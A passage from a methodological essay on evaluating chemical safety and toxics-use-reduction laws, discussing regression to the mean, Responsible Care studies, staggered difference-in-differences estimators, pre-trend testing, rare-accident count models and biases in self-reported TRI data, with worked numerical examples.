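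The correction is much larger for catastrophes. Suppose counties average 0.02 catastrophes per decade, and the standard deviation of their underlying rates is also 0.02. Counties that have just had one will average about 0.04 in the next decade. Even if such a county's new law has no effect, it has a 96% chance of going from one catastrophe to none.

Nevada set up its chemical accident program in 1991, after a 1988 explosion at the PEPCON plant, which made a rocket fuel ingredient, and a 1991 chlorine leak in Henderson. Contra Costa County, California, adopted its Industrial Safety Ordinance in 1998 after a series of accidents at local refineries and chemical plants. In both places, a simple before-and-after comparison would count the accidents that led to the law in the "before" period.

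Inflated accident counts before adoption are less of a concern in New Jersey, which passed its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act in 1986 largely in response to Bhopal. The accident in India did not add to New Jersey's own count, but the state had also had chemical releases, so an evaluator should still check whether the years before the law were unusually bad.

Hauer's method corrects only for bad luck. A disaster also frightens managers and insurers, who might have made plants safer without a law. Comparing the county with others that had equally bad records but passed no law would account for some of this effect, as long as the counties were otherwise alike. If there are no such counties, the evaluator should at least leave the triggering accidents out of the "before" period and use earlier years.

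### Two studies of Responsible Care

Self-selection is an even bigger problem when firms decide whether to join. For example, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) found that facilities with larger emissions were more likely to take part in EPA's 33/50 Program, a voluntary scheme to cut emissions of 17 toxic chemicals. Some of those facilities may have been having a year of unusually high emissions.

Responsible Care is a closer parallel to a planning mandate. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, launched it in 1988 and requires its members to take part. As Coglianese and Nash describe it, managers must assess their accident risks, write an emergency plan, train their staff and inform the surrounding community, but the program does not require a particular technology. Firms can avoid these duties by staying out of the association.

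Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, credit Finger and Gamper-Rabindran with the first rigorous study of whether Responsible Care reduced accidents. That study covered 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that participation cut accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. Li and colleagues studied a requirement, in force from 2005, that members obtain certification from an independent auditor, and found that it had no statistically significant effect on accidents.

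#### The instrument for joining

A simple comparison of members and non-members would be misleading. In Li and colleagues' data for 1995 to 2010, members' plants had an accident in 0.81% of plant-years, compared with 0.64% for other plants. But members' plants also released more than twice as much air pollution and belonged to much larger firms.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran dealt with this self-selection by using pressure from pollution regulators as an instrument, which is something that affects whether a firm joins but has no other connection to accidents. In a simple linear version, the effect of joining is the instrument's effect on accidents divided by its effect on membership. If stronger pressure raises membership by 10 percentage points and is associated with 0.3 fewer accidents per 100 plants, the estimated effect of membership is 0.3/0.1, or 3 fewer accidents per 100 plants.

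This works only if pollution regulation does not affect accidents in any other way (the exclusion assumption). In favour of this assumption, Li and colleagues note that only a small share of the air pollutants that EPA classes as hazardous are likely to cause accidents. But a plant that responds to pollution rules by fixing leaky valves or storing less solvent could also lower its risk of fire. The division magnifies even a small direct effect. If 0.2 of the 0.3 came directly from pollution rules, membership would account for only 1 accident per 100 plants.

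Evaluators can't test the exclusion assumption directly, but they can look for signs that it fails. For example, they can check whether regulatory pressure predicts accidents where it could not have affected membership, such as before Responsible Care began in 1988. If it does, regulatory pressure is linked to accidents through something other than membership.

An instrument also has to predict who joins. The pollution rules did not predict membership in Li and colleagues' later sample, where neither the number of air pollution inspections nor the county's failure to meet air quality standards had a significant effect. The hazardous share of the firm's emissions had no significant effect either, but large firms and publicly traded firms were more likely to belong. Researchers therefore can't assume that the instrument would work in another period, though these results don't show that it was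 weak in the earlier sample.

The size of the estimates is another reason for doubt. If a drop of 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year is a 69.3% reduction, members would have had about 4.3 without the program. For accidents involving process safety or breaches of the program's codes, the study reports a drop of 5.75, or 85.9%, which implies 6.7 without the program. Those accidents are a subset of all accidents, so their rate cannot be higher unless the two percentages refer to different groups of plants.

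Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched members to non-members with similar observed characteristics and estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the main estimate. Matching can't remove unobserved differences, but it doesn't rely on the instrument. Both methods show a reduction, but of very different sizes, so the direction of the effect is more believable than the main estimate of 69.3%.

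#### Why the results need not conflict

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated the effect of belonging to Responsible Care, while Li and colleagues estimated the effect of adding outside auditors for firms that already belonged. If those firms were already following the safety codes, the auditors would have had little left to improve.

The second study also could not have detected a moderate effect. It covered 150 accidents. Members had 32 in the ten years before certification and 23 in the six years after, while non-members had 59 and 36. The estimated effect was an increase in the accident rate of 0.09 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.27. Members' average accident rate was 0.81%, so the 95% confidence interval just includes a halving of that rate. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a reduction only if the reduction was more than nine-tenths.

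In the version that estimated a separate effect for each year, the only significant reduction was in 2009. Members had no accidents that year, but they also had none in 2004, before certification began.

Li and colleagues also ran a model of membership similar to the earlier one, using data from 1995 to 2010, and found no significant reduction, which is harder to reconcile. They suggest that the program worked mainly in its early years or for its early members, or that other firms caught up. It seems likely that other firms caught up. Once the OSHA and EPA accident rules required non-members to do much of what Responsible Care called for, non-members were no longer an untreated comparison group. But the first estimate could also have been wrong, and we can't tell from these studies which explanation is true.

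### Improving the comparison

Li and colleagues used fixed effects, as did Bui and Kapon, giving each plant its own baseline and each year its own national average. This removes any constant difference between plants, such as being on an old site or in a permanently greener state. It does not remove differences that change over time, and the events that lead to a law often create such differences.

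Another option is to compare plants on either side of a state border, because they share a regional economy and often the same labour market. The states still have different legislatures, so the political reasons one of them adopted the law can still bias the comparison. There may also be too few chemical plants near any one border to detect an effect on accidents, and plant managers can learn safety practices from their neighbours across the border.

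If a law covers some chemicals and not others, the uncovered ones provide a third difference. In the invented example from the first section, releases fell by 20 thousand pounds more at covered plants than at uncovered ones. Suppose releases of chemicals outside the law also fell by 7 thousand pounds more in the adopting state. Local pressure or a recession could explain that part, so the estimate shrinks to 20 − 7 = 13 thousand pounds. The subtraction assumes that such pressures change releases of both sets of chemicals by the same amount. Even then, the estimate is too high if firms replace covered chemicals with uncovered ones, and too low if planning leads them to cut both.

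Bui and Kapon used similar reasoning to rule out the Clean Air Act as the cause of their results. The reductions were larger for chemicals the Act does not regulate, the opposite of what one would expect if the Act had caused them. They first had to correct the TRI's labels, which marked only two of the 17 chemicals in the 33/50 Program as regulated under the Act when all 17 were.

Evaluators can also look for an instrument for the law. *Unnatural Experiments?* compares ordinary difference-in-differences with estimates that use political variables as instruments for workers' compensation benefits. *Can Policy Changes Be Treated as Natural Experiments?* uses the timing of state elections as an instrument for changes in cigarette and beer taxes, and finds sizable differences from the usual estimates. Political instruments are risky for planning mandates because a legislature that passes a mandate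 may also hire more inspectors or tighten other rules, and the instrument would then pick up the combined effect.

When none of these methods is convincing, the evaluator can ask how wrong the parallel trends assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose that before the law, the gap between covered and uncovered plants never changed by more than 4,000 pounds in a year. If the underlying trends diverged no faster after the law, that divergence could account for up to 12,000 pounds after three years. An estimated reduction of 20,000 pounds would then become a range of 8,000 to 32,000, before allowing for sampling error. For the same estimate after five years, the range would include zero. The range is wide, but readers can see what they must assume to conclude that the law worked.

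### Inference with few adopting states

Bennear's sample included over 31,000 plants, but only 14 states adopted mandatory planning, and statewide shocks do not average out across a state's plants. With 50 states, the average is about 620 plants per state. If only 1% of the variation in plants' outcomes comes from such shocks, the true standard error is about 2.7 times the one calculated by treating plants as independent.

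One of Bui and Kapon's results may be an example of this. They looked separately at 11 states that had set numerical goals for cutting pollution. Releases in those states were about 17% higher after the programs began and about 32% higher after the deadline for meeting the goals, both statistically significant increases. Bui and Kapon found this hard to explain, but suggested that the small number of states and the Clean Air Act might partly explain it. The increases disappeared when they left out chemicals regulated under the Act. These results don't show that setting a goal makes firms pollute more.

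Researchers usually account for correlation among plants in the same state by clustering standard errors by state, which allows the correlation to follow any pattern. This works well when many states adopt and many do not. With only a few adopters, clustered standard errors tend to be too small, because the data contain little information about how much outcomes in those states vary by chance.

The econometricians Timothy Conley and Christopher Taber proposed getting around this by using the states that did not adopt to learn about chance variation. Suppose an evaluator compares Massachusetts alone with the 36 states without mandatory planning. In a simple version of the method, the evaluator pretends that each of the 36 adopted the law in the same year as Massachusetts and calculates its "effect". If three of them show a reduction at least as large as the one in Massachusetts, then 4 of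 the 37 states do, and the p-value is about 11%. Adding more Massachusetts plants to the data would not necessarily lower it.

This assumes that chance variation is similar in the adopting state and the others. A small state with a few large plants will have much noisier averages than Texas, so the evaluator has to adjust for size. For a single county such as Contra Costa, it may be hard to find even 19 similar counties, the minimum needed for a p-value of 5%.

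## Deciding when the law began to have an effect

Difference-in-differences needs a date that separates "before" from "after", and a planning mandate has several possible dates. Firms hear about a bill, a governor signs it, an agency writes the rules, and the duty to plan may begin years later. If the chosen date is too late, the baseline includes part of the law's effect. If it is too early, the "after" period includes years in which the law had not yet changed anything, and the estimated average effect is too small.

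### Possible start dates in Massachusetts

Industry and activists negotiated TURA, the Massachusetts planning law, while a 1990 ballot question on chemical bans looked possible, according to the Toxics Use Reduction Institute's *History & Accomplishments*. The planning dates below come from *Section 11* of the statute (Massachusetts Legislature).

| Event | Date | Why firms might respond |
|---|---|---|
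| Talks over the bill | Before July 1989 | They might face bans |
| Governor signs the law | July 24, 1989 | They know they will have to report and plan |
| First reporting year | 1990 | They have to add up their chemical use and waste |
| State's deadline for plan criteria | January 1, 1991 | They learn what a plan must contain |
| Notice to employees | About January 1, 1994 | They have to say what the plan will cover |
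| First plans due | July 1, 1994 | They have to list the measures they will take |
| Plan updates due | July 1, 1996 | They have to revisit the plan |

The date of the first inspection differs from plant to plant because state inspectors read the plan during general environmental visits, as the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Program's *Report on the Toxics Use Reduction Program* describes.

The law's apparent effect depends heavily on the date chosen. The Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection's *1997 Toxics Use Reduction Information Release* (1999) shows that on-site toxic releases fell 73%, from 20.6 million pounds in 1990 to 5.5 million in 1997. The drop is 52% if measured from 1993, the last full year before plans were due, and 31% if measured from 1995, the last full year before the updates. About 60% of the fall in pounds since 1990 came before any firm had to have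 a plan.

Suppose the evaluator dates the law's effect from the plan deadline and assumes that, without the law, each quantity would have kept changing by the same yearly percentage as in 1990–93. The table compares that projection with the actual quantities, in millions of pounds.

| | 1990 | 1993 | 1997, projected | 1997, actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases, as reported | 20.6 | 11.5 | 5.3 | 5.5 | +4% |
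| Releases, adjusted for production | 20.6 | 12.2 | 6.1 | 4.2 | −31% |
| Waste, as reported | 106.2 | 95.8 | 83.5 | 82.4 | −1% |
| Waste, adjusted for production | 106.2 | 101.6 | 95.8 | 62.4 | −35% |

In the unadjusted figures, neither series changed trend when the plans came due. After adjustment for production, both ended up about a third below the projection. The results differ because output fell slightly between 1990 and 1993, then rose by 17% in 1994 alone and by about 41% by 1997. The state's adjustment assumes that waste rises in proportion to output. If some waste comes from cleaning tanks and starting up machines, and so does not grow with output, the adjusted figures would have improved as output rose, even without plans.

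These are also before-and-after figures for a single state. Stavins and Miller report that up to 40% of the decline in Massachusetts's reported releases may come from the way reporting thresholds cut off the data.

The program's benefit-cost study has a similar problem. Currier and Van Atten (1997), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act*, put the law's benefits about $14 million above its costs for 1990–97. From a survey of firms, they credited the law with $37 million of savings in operating costs in 1990–93, years in which they record no spending on plans. The firms may well have saved that money because they had started tracking their chemicals. But an evaluator who counted only from 1994 would find about $43 million in savings against more than $50 million in costs, and the law would seem to lose money. (Neither version puts a value on better health.)

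The right date depends on the question. To evaluate the whole law, including the threat of bans that helped produce it, an evaluator should start with the first serious news of the bill. To isolate the effect of the duty to plan, the evaluator would naturally start around the beginning of 1994 and include the earlier response to reporting in the baseline. The evaluator should choose the date from documents before looking at the outcomes, because someone who tries all seven dates and reports the largest drop may well find one even if the law had no effect.

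Whatever the date, the effect will probably appear gradually. Kidde Fenwal, a maker of fire suppression equipment, asked the state for help in late 1994 and had cut its air emissions by 75% by the end of 1996. Currier and Van Atten's figures for capital spending on toxics reduction rise every year, from $0.4 million in 1990 to a projected $7.2 million in 1997. The effect may later level off, since firms surveyed for the Toxics Use Reduction Institute's *Program Assessment at the 20 Year Mark* found planning most useful in the first two cycles.

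### Anticipation

If plants cut releases in anticipation of the plan deadline, an evaluator who uses the year before the deadline as the baseline will underestimate the law's effect. Suppose each covered plant releases 100,000 pounds a year before the law passes, 90,000 once it passes and 75,000 after the deadline, while releases from uncovered plants don't change. The law has reduced annual releases by 25,000 pounds per plant, but the evaluator will find a reduction of only 15,000.

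The error can also go the other way. A manager who expects to have to show progress may put off a cheap improvement until it will count as progress. If the delay raises releases to 105 just before the deadline, the estimate becomes 30.

Evaluators usually treat changes that appear before a law takes effect as a sign that the covered and uncovered firms were never comparable. The economists Anup Malani and Julian Reif argued that such changes may instead be part of the law's effect. In their study of how limits on lawsuits affected the supply of doctors, treating them as anticipation roughly doubled the estimated effect.

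Anticipation and a prior trend can look identical on a chart, but an evaluator can check a few things:

- When did the groups start to diverge? Firms cannot anticipate a law they haven't heard of, so a gap that was widening before the bill suggests a prior trend.
- Which firms changed? Plants that were clearly too small to be covered had no reason to prepare. If they improved as well, something else was probably going on.
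- What happened where a similar bill narrowly failed? Firms there had much the same reason to prepare, and would have lost it after the vote.
- Did the improvement slow down after the deadline? It should if firms had merely brought work forward. A prior trend would have carried on.

None of these checks is conclusive. A popular movement can produce both a bill and cleaner factories at about the same time.

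The most useful check is impossible in Massachusetts with the TRI, because its first usable year, 1988, is the only full year before enactment. Some firms had certainly started preventing pollution earlier. Bill McGowan, who left the Nashua Corporation to join the state's technical assistance office in 1991, said that Nashua had long been doing so under names like "yield improvement" and "cost reduction". In data starting in 1988, such a company would be hard to distinguish from one preparing for the law.

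If earlier data exist, the evaluator can set the baseline before the first news of the bill, but parallel trends must then hold over a longer period, which is less plausible. The evaluator should also drop comparison states with a similar bill pending, since firms there may be preparing for it. Using the wrong start date for some firms causes errors related to those from anticipation, and *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* (2025) addresses both problems together.

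### When states adopt at different times

States began their pollution prevention programs between 1984 and 1997. For years, the standard way to analyse such staggered adoption was a two-way fixed effects regression, which includes fixed effects for plants and years and estimates a single effect of the law. That estimate can be badly wrong when the effect grows over time.

Take two states with equal releases. One adopts the law in year 1 and the other in year 2.

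| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Late adopter | 100 | 100 | 90 |

Without the law, both states would have stayed at 100. Between years 0 and 1, the early adopter falls by 10 and the late adopter does not change, so difference-in-differences correctly gives −10. Between years 1 and 2, the late adopter falls by 10 because of its new law, but the early adopter falls by another 10 because the effect of its law is still growing. Comparing the late adopter with the early one gives zero, even though the law lowered the figure in both states.

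The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that the regression estimate is a weighted average of all such two-group comparisons, including those that use earlier adopters as the comparison group. Here the two comparisons get equal weight, and the estimate is −5. The true effects are −10 and −20 for the early adopter and −10 for the late one, an average of about −13.

We can also see the problem in the weight that each of the three effects receives. As Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, explains, the weight depends on the part of a unit's treatment status that the unit and year averages do not predict. The early adopter has the law in two years out of three, and everyone has it in year 2, so those averages predict a value of 1.17 for the early adopter in year 2. The actual value is 1, so the weight is negative. The three weights work out at 1, −½ and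 ½:

*1 × (−10) − ½ × (−20) + ½ × (−10) = −5*

The estimate becomes less accurate if the law reduces the early adopter's releases by more in year 2. If those releases had fallen by another 30 that year instead of another 10, the estimated effect of the law would be an increase of 5 releases.

### Repairing the comparison

Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna's solution is to make only comparisons in which the comparison group has no law yet, and to average them afterwards:

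1. Group the states by the year in which they adopted.
2. For each group, take the last year before adoption as the baseline, or an earlier year if firms anticipated the law.
3. For each later year, calculate the group's change since its baseline.
4. Subtract the change over the same years in states that never adopted, or had not yet adopted by that later year. The result is a group-time effect.
5. Average the group-time effects, for instance in proportion to the number of covered plants in each.

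In symbols, for the group that adopts in year g, observed in year t:

*Effect(g, t) = (group's outcome in t − group's outcome in g − 1) − (comparison outcome in t − comparison outcome in g − 1)*

With only the two states above, the method can recover just one of the three effects, the early adopter's first year, because nobody is without the law in year 2. Adding a third state that never adopts and stays at 100 gives −10, −20 and −10. (The old regression would then give −10, which is closer to the truth but ignores the early adopter's second year altogether.)

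States that never adopt the law can serve as comparisons throughout, but they may differ politically from those that do. States that adopt later are often more similar to early adopters, but fewer remain for comparison as more of them pass the law, and firms there may already be preparing for it.

An event study estimates a law's effect by year since adoption, which suits a law that phases in because a single average would hide changes over time. In one of Bui and Kapon's results, plants in states offering pollution prevention grants reported about 12% more releases at first. That difference shrank by about 3 percentage points a year and became a reduction after four years.

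The conventional event-study regression also has a weighting problem. Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham showed that if the law works differently in different adoption groups, the estimate for one year can include effects from other years, so a plot can show a trend before adoption when there was none. They estimate a separate path for each group, comparing it with states that never adopt or the last to adopt, and then average the paths, weighting each group by its size. Even with this method, an evaluator should check which states contribute to each estimate. In the three-state example, the estimate for one year after adoption comes entirely from the early adopter.

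The old regression may mislead less often in practice than these examples suggest. Hull used AI agents to help replicate 1,430 estimates from 116 economics papers and reran them with newer methods. The sign changed in 14.9% of comparisons with a method like Callaway and Sant'Anna's. It changed in 12.0% of comparisons with imputation, which fits a model to observations without the policy and uses it to predict what would have happened to the others without it. Some of those changes were noise. Hull estimates a 0.7% to 2.4% chance that the old regression gives a statistically significant result with the wrong sign. This estimate covers only the weighting problem, because a failure of parallel trends would affect both old and new methods.

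The new methods are also less precise. Standard errors were 40% larger on average with the first method and 9% larger with imputation. With a 40% larger standard error, a study needs nearly twice as much data for the same power, and evaluators of rare accidents can seldom get that much.

Hull's reassuring results don't apply to Bui and Kapon's study. In Hull's sample, 7% of units on average had the policy from the start and 40% never got it. In Bui and Kapon's data, about a third of the plants were in states that already had a program in 1988, and from 1992 to 2003 almost no states without a program remained for comparison. If the programs' effects grew over time, the 11% estimate is probably too small, and if they faded, it may be too large. The newer methods could produce estimates without this bias for only the first few years.

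Bennear's 2007 study of mandatory planning should be less exposed to this problem, because 36 states never adopted a planning requirement. But that study and Bui and Kapon's 2011 study came out years before these estimators. Rerunning both analyses with them would take little work and would be a useful check. Baker and colleagues' *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, a practitioner's guide in the *Journal of Economic Literature* (2026), is a good place to start.

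### Why passing a pre-trend test proves little

Evaluators usually go ahead with their analysis if they find no statistically significant difference in trends before the law. The econometrician Jonathan Roth has shown that this check protects against bias much less than it seems to.

A test for differing trends before the law can miss a real difference because the test has low power. Suppose releases at covered plants are already falling by 2 thousand pounds a year relative to uncovered plants, and the evaluator can estimate this drift with a standard error of 2 thousand. The test will detect the drift only about 17% of the time. If the drift continues, five years after the law it will look like a reduction of 10 thousand pounds, even if the law had no effect.

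Passing the test can even make the bias worse. If releases are already drifting downward, the years before the law will look flat when the last of them happens to be unusually high. The evaluator then measures the law's effect from that year, which exaggerates the reduction. These cases will be overrepresented among the studies that pass the test and are therefore published.

Bui and Kapon's falsification test, which moved the adoption date back by a year, gave an estimate of +1.5% with a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 8%, which would be most of the 11% reduction they attribute to the programs, to a rise of about 11%. The test also doesn't isolate earlier trends, because the years after the false date include those after the real adoption. Moving the date back by four years is even less informative because only Nebraska adopted after 1992,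 so plants in every other adopting state would have no "before" years in the data.

### Bounds on trend violations

Ashesh Rambachan and Roth replace the pass-or-fail test with a range of estimates, like the one calculated earlier from the largest yearly change in the gap before the law. The evaluator can also calculate what multiple of that change would overturn the conclusion. The earlier figures were a reduction of 20 thousand pounds after three years and a largest change of 4 thousand pounds a year, so the multiple is 20/(3 × 4), or about 1.7. A reader who thinks the trends could have diverged twice as fast after the law as they ever did before it cannot conclude from these figures that the law worked.

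Another version suits a gap that was already widening steadily, say by 3 thousand pounds a year. Continuing that trend for three years accounts for 9 of the 20 thousand, leaving 11. If the yearly increase can itself change by up to M thousand pounds each year, the projection could be off by M + 2M + 3M, or 6M, after three years. The range is then 11 ± 6M, which includes zero once M reaches about 1.8. Both calculations leave out sampling error, which would widen the ranges.

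The bounds require several years of data from before firms began responding to the law. If firms anticipated the law, their early response will count as a trend violation and make the range too wide, so the evaluator should deal with anticipation first. Massachusetts has only one year of TRI data before enactment, which is not enough to measure a yearly change for comparison, so the evaluator would have to choose M using other states or judgment.

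### Counting rare accidents

Ordinary difference-in-differences can predict a negative accident rate when accidents are rare. It assumes that, without the law, the rates at covered and uncovered plants would have changed by the same amount. Suppose the rate at uncovered plants falls from 8 accidents per 1,000 facility-years to 4, while covered plants start at 2. The predicted rate for covered plants is then −2. It makes more sense to assume that both rates would have changed by the same proportion, which gives 1.

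Poisson difference-in-differences uses this proportional assumption. It models the logarithm of the expected count, which is never zero, so actual counts of zero cause no trouble. With two groups and two periods, the effect is a ratio of ratios. Suppose accidents fall from 40 to 18 at covered plants and from 60 to 45 at uncovered ones, with equal exposure throughout:

*(18/40) / (45/60) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6*

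The estimated reduction is 40%. Under the Poisson model, the standard error of the log ratio is √(1/40 + 1/18 + 1/60 + 1/45), or 0.35. Even with 163 accidents, the 95% interval runs from a 70% reduction to an 18% increase.

The econometrician Jeffrey Wooldridge has extended this to staggered adoption by giving each adoption group its own effect in each year, as Callaway and Sant'Anna do for ordinary outcomes. The model of the average count must be right, but the counts do not have to follow a Poisson distribution. If accidents cluster, the evaluator can keep the estimate and adjust the standard errors.

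When accidents are very rare, many of those separate effects will be useless, because a small state with no accidents in a given year gets an estimated reduction of 100%. Pooling several years after adoption helps but hides how the effect grew. Software may also drop every plant that never had an accident, which would be about 93% of plants over ten years at a rate of one accident per 142 facility-years. Dropping them does not change the estimated ratio if every plant appears in every year.

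For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a plant had an accident this year, *Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity* (2026) offers an alternative that accounts for each unit's record before the policy. Every such record among the covered units must also appear in the comparison group. A covered plant with accidents three years in a row might have no match.

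Pollution data contain zeros too, and evaluators often take logarithms of them. Since the logarithm of zero is undefined, many add 1 first. Jiafeng Chen and Roth showed that the estimated effect then depends on the unit of measurement whenever the law causes some plants to stop releasing pollution. Suppose every plant releases 100 pounds and the law leads half of them to stop. Average releases fall by 50%. With log(1 + releases), the average change is −2.3 if the evaluator measures in pounds, −0.02 in tons and −5.4 in grams.

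Dropping the zeros is no better. Bui and Kapon used the logarithm of releases. Their data cover 103,776 plant-years, but their main regression for chemicals outside the Clean Air Act includes only 73,189. The rest are presumably years in which a plant released none of those chemicals. If so, a plant that eliminated them because of a state program would drop out of the regression in the year it succeeded. A Poisson regression would keep that plant and estimate the percentage change in average pounds released. The evaluator can analyse whether a plant stopped releasing the chemicals altogether as a separate yes-or-no outcome.

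## Checking self-reported pollution and injury data

Most of the figures an evaluator uses come from the firms themselves. Plants calculate their own entries in the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), and American injury statistics start from logs that employers keep. If firms leave things out, the totals are too low, but the estimated effect of a law is biased only if the share they leave out changes.

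### When an undercount biases the estimate

Suppose a group of plants has 1,000 injuries a year and a law reduces this to 800. If the reporting probability is 60% throughout, the record shows 600 injuries before the law and 480 after it, which is still a 20% reduction. With p for the reporting probability:

*Reported ratio = (p after × injuries after) / (p before × injuries before)*

If the share of injuries reported stays the same, it cancels out of the before-and-after comparison, and the estimated percentage effect is unbiased. If the share rises to 75%, the record shows 600 injuries in both periods, and the law appears to have had no effect. If it falls to 54%, the record shows 432 injuries after the law, an apparent reduction of 28%.

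Difference-in-differences requires a slightly weaker assumption, because the reporting probability can change over time as long as it changes by the same proportion at covered and uncovered firms. For example, a clearer national form that leads all firms to report 10% more wouldn't bias the estimate. But the estimate would be biased if the law itself changed how covered firms report, which the next section discusses.

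A constant undercount doesn't bias the estimated percentage change in injuries, but it does bias the estimated number prevented. In this example, an evaluator would estimate that 120 injuries were prevented when the true number is 200. The undercount also reduces statistical power because the data contain fewer events. At a reporting probability of 60%, a study needs 1.7 times as much exposure. Detecting a halving from 1 accident per 100 facility-years would take about 7,800 facility-years in each group, up from 4,700 with full reporting.

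### How a plant arrives at its TRI figure

The TRI and the Massachusetts planning law use much the same tests to decide which plants they cover. The usual thresholds in both are 25,000 pounds a year for making or processing a chemical and 10,000 pounds for any other use. They apply to each chemical separately and depend on the amount made, processed or used, not the amount released. A metal shop that cleans parts with 9,900 pounds of solvent a year and lets it all evaporate therefore doesn't have to report it, while a chemical plant that makes a million pounds of the same solvent and loses ten pounds does.

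Many of the figures are estimates. The law doesn't require plants to monitor their releases for the TRI, according to EPA's *TRI Data Quality Process* (last updated in January 2026). Plants often use measurements they already have for other reasons. If they have none, or know the measurements are unrepresentative, they must make "reasonable estimates". They might multiply production by a standard emission factor, or use a mass balance, which subtracts the amount of a chemical that left in products and waste from the amount that came in.

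Mass balance works well when most of the chemical escapes. The National Academies' *Accuracy of Toxic Chemical Release Estimates* gives the hypothetical example of a lock manufacturer that buys 30,000 pounds of solvent to clean locks and ships 2,000 pounds away as waste, so about 28,000 pounds must have gone into the air.

Mass balance fails when releases are tiny compared with the amount handled. The same report describes a plant making 5 million pounds of ethylene a day, whose inputs and outputs balanced to within 1%. But 1% is 50,000 pounds a day, and other methods put the plant's emissions at 191 pounds a day. At another pair of plants, a mass balance for methyl compounds gave emissions of −189,000 pounds, while EPA's emission factors gave about 37,000 pounds.

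A plant that improves its method of estimating releases may be more of a problem for an evaluator than one that always uses the same poor method. If an emission factor overstates a plant's releases by 50% and the plant then starts measuring them, its reported releases fall by a third even though its pollution has not changed. The TRI's Form R records how the plant calculated its releases, and this information is public (EPA 2018). The evaluator can check whether large drops in reported releases coincide with a change of method, and whether such changes are more common at covered plants.

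The TRI can match another database even when its figures are wrong. According to the same EPA document, Illinois and Minnesota put TRI figures directly into their submissions to the national emissions inventory, and Indiana lets EPA fill gaps with them. In those states, the two sources may agree because the inventory's figures came from the TRI.

Each year EPA checks the figures by contacting plants that report the largest increases or decreases. In some years it also contacts plants that repeat the previous year's figure exactly, or that report almost no air releases despite holding a lot of a volatile chemical. These checks should catch gross errors but are less likely to catch an estimate that is 30% too low every year. That kind of error, however, also distorts an estimated percentage effect the least.

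### Chemicals that drop off the register

When a plant's use of a chemical falls below the threshold, the plant can stop reporting it. Anyone who adds up the register then counts the plant's releases of that chemical as zero, even if they have barely changed.

Stavins and Miller illustrate this with a plant that reports 500 pounds of releases for each of two chemicals in 1992. In 1993 it reports 495 pounds for the first and nothing for the second, because it used less of the second than the threshold. What happened to its total of 1,000 pounds depends on what we assume about the second chemical:

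- If its releases stopped, the total is 495 pounds, a fall of about half.
- If they fell by 5%, the average yearly decline among reported chemicals, the total is 495 + 475 = 970 pounds, a fall of 3%.
- If they stayed at 500 pounds, the total is 995 pounds, a fall of 0.5%.

In *What do we really know?*, Bennear (2008) applied this reasoning to Massachusetts and estimated that plants dropping below reporting thresholds may account for up to 40% of the state's reported decline, the upper limit mentioned earlier. Massachusetts is well suited to this analysis because plants there report their chemical use as well as their releases, and because the state has a lower threshold for many chemicals. Once a plant exceeds a federal threshold for one chemical, it must report every listed chemical it uses in amounts over 10,000 pounds.

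Her draft in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004) sets out the calculation. Between 1990 and 1999 there were 3,758 cases in which a plant reported a chemical one year and not the next. The state's form has an optional question asking why, and plants answered it in about a third of these cases. In two-thirds of those answers, plants said they still used the chemical, but in amounts below the threshold. In only about 5% did they say they had eliminated the chemical without a substitute.

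Bennear used these answers to predict the reason in the remaining cases, mainly from how close the plant had been to the threshold. She then calculated total releases, on and off site, under the same three assumptions. The figures below are in millions of pounds.

| Releases of a chemical after its use fell below the threshold | 1991 | 1999 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 43.3 | 20.0 | −54% |
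| Kept falling by about 5% a year | 45.2 | 28.8 | −36% |
| Stayed at the last reported level | 45.3 | 31.3 | −31% |

The 40% comes from the gap between the first and last rows, which is 23 of the 54 percentage points. The share fell to about 15% when she counted only the plants that gave an explanation.

The worst case is probably too pessimistic, since a plant that uses less solvent will usually release less of it. Bennear points out that when plants returned to the register, their releases averaged 796 pounds more than in their last report. But those plants returned because their use had risen again, so their releases are weak evidence about the plants that stayed away. The correction also adds releases for chemicals that left the register, but not for chemicals that plants were already using in small amounts before they first had to report them. Including those would raise the earlier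 totals and make the estimated decline larger.

The thresholds could account for more than 40% of the decline, however, if it is measured from 1990 instead of 1991. From 1990, reported releases fell by 37%, but the worst-case decline was only 0.6%, so the thresholds could account for nearly all of the reported decline. The starting year matters because reported off-site transfers rose sharply between 1990 and 1991.

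Bennear also found that thresholds can distort comparisons between plants. The published paper concludes that quartile rankings by reported releases may be wrong up to 45% of the time, but a table in the draft suggests 55%. In that table, 2,950 of 6,590 rankings (45%) stay the same when the missing releases are added under the worst-case assumption, so the published figure may be the share of rankings that were right. The error is greatest among plants that look clean. About two-thirds of those in the lowest quartile would move to a dirtier one, while about a quarter of those in the highest would move to a cleaner one. An evaluator who matches covered plants to uncovered ones by reported releases could therefore pair a clean plant with one that merely stays below the thresholds.

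Comparing states should remove some of the distortion, because the federal thresholds are the same everywhere, but it won't remove all of it. Massachusetts plants reported average releases of about 23,000 pounds, compared with 166,000 pounds elsewhere. If they also use smaller quantities, the same percentage cut in use will push more of their chemicals below the threshold, so the same clean-up will look larger in Massachusetts. For this reason, the draft does not estimate the national bias.

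Reporting thresholds can most easily distort the number of chemicals a plant reports, one of the three outcomes in Bennear's 2007 study of mandatory planning. A plant that cuts its use of a solvent from 10,500 pounds to 9,500 has reduced it by less than 10%, but if that takes it below the reporting threshold, the plant counts as having dropped a chemical. For pounds released, the evaluator can run the analysis twice, once with zeros for chemicals that are no longer reported and once with their last reported values. If the law appears to reduce releases in both analyses, thresholds are unlikely to explain the result.

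### Air monitors and Benford's law

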